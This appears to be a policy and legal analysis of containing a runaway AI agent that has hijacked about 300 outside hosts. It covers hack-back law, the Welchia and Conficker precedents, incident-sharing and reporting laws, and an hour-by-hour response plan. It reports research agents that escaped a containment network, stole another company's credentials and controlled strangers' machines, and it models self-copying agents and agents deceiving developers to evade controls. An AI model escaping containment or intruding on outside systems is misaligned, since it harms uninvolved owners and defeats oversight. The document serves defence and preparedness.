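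The victim of an attack can see only the last computer the traffic passed through. If an attacker goes through two other machines first, the victim sees the second. Baker would require good evidence before anyone acts, but even good evidence leads to mistakes when there are many targets. A defender who was right about 95 percent of 300 suspected hosts would still enter 15 computers that had nothing to do with the agent.

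Even when the defender finds the right machine, its owner is usually innocent. Baker cited research suggesting that some attackers prefer servers they control, and asked why the law should presume that a command server belongs to another victim. In the running example, all 300 hosts do belong to victims. Baker argued more persuasively that an owner who has already lost control of a machine loses little more if someone looks inside to trace the intruder. But looking doesn't stop the agent, and the risk to the owner increases once the defender starts deleting things.

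The attacker may also retaliate. The hackers who flooded the FBI's systems during the Flax Typhoon operation gave up when they realised whom they were attacking, and Raghavan and colleagues warn that a private company wouldn't have that protection. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* adds that operations against criminals could provoke the foreign states that work with them. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus would limit this risk by starting with cryptocurrency scammers and ransomware gangs. A runaway agent may have no state behind it, but a defender could still provoke a state by entering one of its government's computers.

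A private operation could also ruin an investigation. Leiserson worried that a company might expose the Justice Department's work just before an indictment. Baker thought a sensible defender would rather collect information than wreck the attacker's machine, and Graves' bill required a plan for preserving evidence. Those are reasonable safeguards if the defender has time to copy the evidence first, but a defender trying to stop a fast-moving agent may not have that time.

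### The worm that tried to help

The Welchia worm automatically cleaned strangers' computers. In August 2003, another worm, Blaster, was spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. Many owners hadn't installed the fix. About a week after Blaster appeared, somebody released Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's update. Its author programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

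Welchia removed Blaster from many machines, but its search for more computers clogged networks with traffic. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network. In September it interrupted the State Department's system for checking visa applicants.

Welchia is weaker evidence against cleaning a fixed list of machines with a tested tool, as the FBI has done. Most of Welchia's harm came from the way it spread, and nobody could call it off. But a tool that followed a runaway agent from host to host would also have to search for new machines, and it could cause similar trouble even if its removal code worked perfectly.

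### If Hugging Face had struck back

If Hugging Face had attacked the intrusion's apparent source on 12 July 2026, it would probably have hit the agents' main launch point, which was the container of a Modal customer who had not attacked anyone.

Destroying the container would have slowed the agents, but their model was still running at OpenAI. Doing so could also have destroyed the logs that Hugging Face later used to reconstruct the attack. If Hugging Face had instead attacked the account that the agents used as a relay, it would have harmed another third party.

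To reach OpenAI, Hugging Face would have had to follow the agents back through at least one of these intermediate systems. Once inside OpenAI's network, it could have ended the test a week early, or disabled the wrong server and left the agents running. OpenAI's responders might also have mistaken Hugging Face for a hostile hacker and spent the weekend fighting it, even though it was the only company that knew what the agents were doing.

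The case is more favorable to Baker's narrower proposal, which would let victims look but not cause damage. Hugging Face retrieved valuable logs from the container. But it could instead have asked Modal to preserve the logs and suspend the container, which would have avoided the legal question and might have stopped the agents' use of it sooner.

### Defensive agents that cross the boundary

Companies increasingly use AI agents to defend their networks, and an agent could hack back without anyone deciding that it should. Raghavan and colleagues describe an agent that scans a company's network and treats a compromised switch as another device to test. If the agent follows the intruder's connection through that switch, it may take countermeasures on a stranger's computer. Liability could fall on the network's operator, the software's developer or the company that deployed the agent.

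Prosecutors would face the same difficulty as with OpenAI, because the company might not have intended the entry. They would have a better case if the company had told the agent to pursue intruders wherever they went. The safest precaution is a firewall that the agent can't change and that blocks its connections to outside systems. An instruction to stay inside the network would be weaker, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a network meant to contain them.

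Two defensive agents could start attacking each other. If a runaway agent attacked company A through company B's server, A's agent might strike B's server, and B's agent might take this for a new attack and strike back. Kerr described a similar chain reaction between human defenders, but people would have more time to notice the mistake and call each other.

Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* observes that the August memorandum doesn't exclude AI agents from government-approved operations. It recommends realistic testing before use, live monitoring, a built-in way to shut the agent down and logs that nobody can alter. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that escaped its limits would be acting outside government supervision, which could leave the company liable. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* adds that this could happen "at machine speed", before a supervisor could intervene.

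### Licensed defenders under a warrant

A compromise would be to let vetted private defenders act under a judge's warrant. The judge would approve the list of hosts and the removal method, and the FBI would supervise. Federal law already lets other people help an officer carry out a search warrant if the officer asks for help and is present. In *United States v. Bach* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld a search of email accounts that Yahoo's technicians had carried out without an officer present.

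The main benefit of letting private defenders hack back would be more skilled people. If one FBI team needed 20 days to test a removal tool on 20 types of machine, five equally capable teams could share the work and finish in four. That would leave ten days of a normal 14-day warrant to remove the agent.

But a licence wouldn't solve the problem of intent, so licensed defenders would be most useful if Congress also created a removal warrant that didn't depend on a crime.

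Companies that can already act on their own authority should be careful about joining such a scheme. Bailey warns that providers acting as a proxy for the government may lose some of their legal powers, because Congress meant those powers for protecting the providers' own services. The cloud company with the three hijacked accounts would probably do better to suspend those accounts under its own terms of service and leave the hosts to others.

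Congress would also have to decide who pays when a licensed defender breaks something. The August memorandum provides for a bond but doesn't say that any of it would go to the owners of damaged computers. Even if owners received all of a $1 million bond, they would get only about $3,300 for each of the 300 hosts. That might replace the dental practice's server but probably not the income it lost while the server was down. Compulsory insurance that paid owners without requiring them to prove negligence would protect them better, and the premiums would give defenders a reason to test their tools.

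## Coordinating the response across organisations

Even without licensed defenders, cleaning up the 300 hosts would involve the developer, a cloud company, dozens of hosting and internet providers, police in at least three countries and up to 300 owners. Nobody can give orders to all of them, so they have to share what they know and agree on when to act. Companies that have just suffered or caused a break-in are often reluctant to do either.

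The evidence may also be more scattered than in an ordinary hacking case. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect agents to spread an attack over several companies' models and platforms. A model company might then see some odd requests, a cloud company a strange login and the victim a break-in, without any of them realising that these were part of the same attack.

### Whom to call

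Under a 2016 US presidential directive, the FBI pursues whoever is responsible for a major cyber incident, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps the victims. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and Japan's JPCERT/CC also warn and advise victims. These national response teams know one another and can pass on a list of addresses within hours, much faster than a mutual legal assistance request. But they mostly can't clean other people's computers themselves.

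Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, which passes warnings between its members. Health-ISAC, which joined Microsoft's suit over RaccoonO365, could reach the security staff of many hospitals at once, though probably not a small dental practice. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a similar centre for AI. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the plan left questions about implementation and legal authority unanswered.

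The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information would be useful in arrangement B, where an agent banned by one model company may try another. But the Forum's members are large AI developers, so most victims of a runaway agent would be outside it.

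The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in January 2025, covers a wider group, including companies that only use AI. It has checklists of what to report about an incident and explains how the agency will pass the information on. Companies can mark how widely others may share the information they report. The playbook is voluntary and gives nobody new powers.

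Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a standard format for alerts about agents, so that a cloud company could act on a model company's warning without a long exchange of emails. They also propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, where model companies, cloud platforms and others would share signs of agent attacks and coordinate their response. Members might notice an attack sooner, but each could still switch off only the part it controls.

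### What the law protects and what still deters sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also lets American companies share "cyber threat indicators" with one another and with the government, including attack commands, malicious addresses and descriptions of how an intruder got past a security control. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the Act's protections cover liability, public-records requests, antitrust law and regulators' use of the information. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that sharing doesn't waive legal privileges. Each protection has gaps, some of which matter more to a developer than to a victim.

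The Act protects a company from lawsuits over sharing an indicator, but not over the break-in that the indicator reveals. A developer that hands over its agent's logs may therefore be giving evidence to people who will sue it. The government may also use shared indicators to prosecute CFAA offences. To be protected from lawsuits over sharing, a company must generally send indicators for the federal government through the Department of Homeland Security's system. It may phone the FBI instead, but that call might not be protected.

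**Privilege.** Companies often have their lawyers hire the technical investigators, hoping that privilege will keep the findings out of court. OpenAI, for example, says CrowdStrike assisted its outside lawyers after the Hugging Face attack. But in 2020 a federal court made Capital One hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had been involved. The 2015 Act preserves privilege when a company shares information with the federal government, but not expressly when it shares with another company. A developer can hold back its lawyers' analysis and still send the victim the facts, such as the addresses of compromised hosts, because facts aren't privileged anyway. This is better than sending nothing, which a cautious lawyer might advise.

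**Privacy.** Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. But the Act overrides other laws, so the cloud company in the running example could give the government the compromised hosts' addresses even if no one's life were in danger. It would be less free to hand over the customers' own messages. Under EU privacy law, an IP address can count as personal data. Network security is a legitimate reason to process such data, but companies must still limit what they send.

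**Antitrust.** Under the Act, competitors may exchange threat information and help one another stop an attack, but the Act doesn't permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. Model companies could tell one another which stolen keys an agent is using, but each should decide for itself whether to close an account.

The repeated lapses also deter organisations from sharing information. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs says some organisations stopped sharing during the 2025 lapse until Congress restored the protections (quoted in Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*).

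### Duties to report

Sharing under the 2015 Act is voluntary. Other laws require reports, but most were not designed to stop an attack in progress.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Can the recipient order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | No |
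| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident at a large developer | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No |
| US critical-infrastructure reporting law (2022), once its implementing rule is in force | A substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | No, but it can demand information |
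| EU's NIS2 Directive | A significant incident at a covered organisation, such as a hospital or cloud company | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report within a month of that | National response team or supervisory authority | The supervisory authority can give binding instructions; a response team mainly advises |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Commission can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

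The deadlines are long compared with how fast an agent could spread. In arrangement C, if copies doubled every three days unchecked, an agent on 300 hosts would be on 600 by a 72-hour deadline and 9,600 by a 15-day one.

The triggers may be a bigger problem. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) counts SB 53 among the recent legal frameworks that address loss of control. But SB 53 covers loss of control as such only if somebody dies or is injured, and there is no report that the Hugging Face attack hurt anyone. Another part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. A better trigger would be any unauthorised entry into an outside system, even if it has not yet caused harm.

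NIS2 is the most useful of the five for stopping an agent because it requires early warnings to authorities that can give instructions, but its duties fall mainly on the organisations that suffer incidents. A German hospital would have to report the agent on its server, while the American developer might not have to report anything under NIS2.

### What Conficker's opponents achieved

The largest test of voluntary cooperation involved Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008. Infected machines generated 250 new web addresses every day and checked them for instructions. Microsoft, ICANN, domain registries, antivirus companies and academic researchers began registering or blocking those addresses before the worm's author could use them. Their coalition became known as the Conficker Working Group.

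Conficker's author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April 2009, using the domain endings of more than 100 countries. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the Department of Homeland Security, reports that the working group had less than three weeks to contact all the registries. Some registries said that blocking the addresses would break their national rules, and others wanted a court order before acting on an address that somebody already owned. China's registry agreed quickly. By 1 April, the group had blocked every address.

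In March, the group failed to register two addresses because of human error, and some infected machines used them to update. The worm's list also included legitimate websites, one of which belonged to Southwest Airlines. The group took down a few legitimate sites by mistake and soon returned them to their owners. No court supervised this, so an owner who objected had to persuade the same people who had taken the site.

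The members kept the author's instructions from reaching most of the infected machines, although nobody had the power to order this. Nearly all the members whom the Rendon Group interviewed thought they had prevented the author from controlling the botnet, but that overstates their success. On 8 April the author installed other malware on some of the infected machines through direct connections between them, which needed no web addresses. The members were also judging their own work, and nobody knows what the author would have done without them.

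The group failed to clean the infected machines. At least five million were still infected when the study was written, and members called the cleanup an "absolute failure". The group's power came from the registries, which controlled addresses but not computers. Some members thought the group should have worked with internet providers from the start, while others thought the cleanup was impossible. The malware's author was never caught, and members considered catching the author a job for the police.

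The group's internal problems would also arise with a runaway agent. By late March about 300 people were on the main mailing list, too many to make decisions, and some worried that the author was reading it. An agent that controlled one member's email could also read the list. The group split into smaller teams, and later recommended hiring two or three people to keep track of the work. Members also wanted an official way to alert the US government, because they had been relying on personal contacts.

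### Preparing before an incident

Personal contacts are less reliable when the emergency starts inside an AI company that the responders have never dealt with. In a 2025 report for RAND, Somani and colleagues recommend that developers set clear rules for escalating a warning, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and track computing resources.

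The advice on escalation closely fits the events of July 2026, since OpenAI's on-call staff had seen warnings but the company's leaders did not learn how important those warnings were. Tracking computing resources could help in arrangement C by showing which machines can run the model. But the recommendations are mainly for governments, developers and researchers. Hosting companies and machine owners also need a plan, because they hold most of the power to act in arrangement C.

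OpenAI has since changed its rules so that monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the staff on duty may end the experiment. If they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause it. If this rule had applied to the security alert of 27 June, the test should have stopped that day, because responders had already confirmed the activity was real. The company is also deciding in advance who may isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart.

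A written plan may still fail. The Future Society (2026), summarising an international meeting on AI incidents, found that response capacity "exists on paper only". Exercises can expose this problem. Alston & Bird advise companies to rehearse a rogue-agent incident with their lawyers, engineers, privacy staff and executives. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a "robot insurgency". An exercise for the 300-host case should also include a cloud company and a few owners who can't be reached by phone.

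### Two lessons from July 2026

On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by comparing stolen credentials. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents had posted Hugging Face credentials to the message board on OpenAI's server at 05:04 on 11 July, 26 minutes after they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. A program that searched the server for other companies' credentials might have revealed the connection nine days sooner. GitHub already runs a similar search on public code and alerts the companies that issued the keys it finds.

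Companies can also compare credentials without revealing them. Each company computes a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same credential. Nobody can practically work out a long, random credential from its hash. Ordinary passwords are easier to guess, so companies should compare those more carefully. An exchange like the one Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose could match hashes automatically, and match server names in the same way.

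The other lesson is that defenders may need their own model to analyse an attack. After commercial models refused the work, Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. A victim that doesn't know whose agent attacked it has another reason to run its own model, because it might otherwise send its evidence to the company responsible. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. Smaller victims may lack the hardware, but a sharing centre could run one for its members.

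### The first three days

Suppose the developer in the running example, an American company, discovers on a Saturday morning that its agent is controlling outside computers. The case falls under arrangement A, and one American cloud company hosts all three hijacked accounts.

| Hours | Calls and actions | Evidence saved | Permissions and orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Developer stops inference, revokes the agent's keys and locks the weights; phones the cloud company, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Agent's logs and messages; snapshots of the machines it ran on | None needed |
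| 1–3 | Cloud company cuts the agent off from all three accounts at once | Copies of the accounts; connection records | Terms of service; customers' consent where possible |
| 3–12 | Both companies compile one list of hosts; the FBI alerts German and Japanese police; providers disconnect the most dangerous machines | Snapshots of rented servers; requests to preserve data abroad | Prosecutors draft a warrant application; the cloud company's lawyers draft a civil order in case a provider refuses to help |
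| 12–24 | Five teams start testing a removal tool; providers and police contact owners | A record of every file the tool would delete | Owners' written consent |
| 24–48 | Owners restore machines from clean backups or, from hour 36, use the tool on the types already tested | Copies of the agent's files before deletion | A judge considers the warrant; Germany and Japan decide under their own laws |
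| 48–72 | FBI cleans the hosts a warrant covers; providers keep the others disconnected; separate teams check the results | Scan results; any further contact with the three accounts | Notices to owners; new applications for hosts found later |

Stopping inference comes first because one company can do it without asking anyone, and it ends the agent's commands to all 300 hosts. The developer should save the contents of memory if that takes a minute or two, but shouldn't keep the agent running longer to collect evidence, since the logs will survive the shutdown. Once the model has stopped, the programs it left behind can't adapt to what the responders do, so the responders can take the hosts offline one at a time.

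The developer must also make sure that it has stopped everything. OpenAI found one more related version of its research model six days after staff had reported that the whole family was shut down. A second team should look for other test runs, modified versions of the model and keys that still work.

From hour 3, one organisation should keep the list of hosts. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would be a sensible choice, since some owners may be nervous about calling the FBI. Each entry needs an address, an owner or provider, a status and the name of whoever is dealing with it. Machines that are attacking others and machines in hospitals come first. A machine that supports patient care may have to stay on, with its outside connections restricted, until the hospital has a replacement.

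The warrant is the least certain part of the plan, because prosecutors have to tell the judge that the developer says it never intended the break-in. The FBI should therefore seek consent from every owner it can reach and use the warrant only for the rest. If the judge refuses the warrant, providers can leave those remaining machines disconnected. The cloud company needs to seek the civil order only if the providers don't cooperate.

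Testing limits how many machines the tool can clean. If each test takes a day, five teams starting at hour 12 can test the tool on ten of the 20 types of machine by hour 60. Owners of the other ten types would have to reinstall their systems or wait.

An absence of complaints is not enough to show that the cleanup worked. The cloud company can keep the three accounts under its own control and record which hosts still contact them. Any host that contacts them still has one of the agent's programs, but a host that doesn't might only be switched off. Someone other than the person who cleaned the machine should scan it again, and the services that issued the stolen credentials should confirm that those credentials no longer work.

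By hour 72, a good result might be 198 clean hosts, 96 disconnected hosts and six that nobody has located, if responders had used connection records to find the other 14 missing hosts. The agent would have stopped on all 300, but the response would be incomplete. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency should keep the list open until owners have cleaned or replaced every disconnected machine.

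A victim that discovered the agent first would protect its own systems, then send the same short list of server names, accounts and credential hashes to the FBI and the security team of every large developer. Each developer could check the list against its own tests. Meanwhile, the cloud company could close the accounts without knowing whose agent was using them.

### If the agent has copied itself

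In arrangement C, the developer should still stop its own model at once, but the copies on other machines can keep working and react to the response. Responders would need to cut off as many copies as possible at the same moment and keep the plan secret until then. They should communicate using phones and devices with no connection to the compromised networks. Only people who have to act should know the time, so a 300-person mailing list like the one used in the Conficker response would be too broad.

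The hosts that can run the model now matter more than the three accounts. Hosting companies would save snapshots of their machines and turn them off. Internet providers would disconnect the machines in homes and offices until their owners could turn them off. The developer can share the digital fingerprint of the model's weights so that owners and hosting companies can look for copies.

Responders would have to choose between acting early and finding more hosts. Suppose all 300 hosts have working copies, and the number doubles every three days. If responders act now and can find 80 percent of them, 60 copies survive and grow to about 67 over the next 12 hours. If they wait those 12 hours and can then find 95 percent, the total grows to about 337, but only about 17 survive. Waiting would be better in this case, unless the agent noticed the preparations or was endangering a hospital, which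 shouldn't have to wait for other organisations.

The warrants and foreign approvals would also have to be ready at the same time, which may not be possible. If Japan needed two more days, responders could ask Japanese internet providers to block the 30 hosts' connections in the meantime. The agent would stay active on any hosts nobody had located and might learn from what happened to the others.

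Responders would need much longer to know whether the response had worked. A single surviving copy would become only about five in the first week, few enough to escape notice, but could reach 300 again after about 25 days. Responders would have to keep watching for at least a month after the last known copy disappeared, and longer if the agent had learned to spread slowly. The effort that ICANN (2010) describes to contain Conficker, a worm that couldn't rewrite itself without its author, lasted nearly a year.
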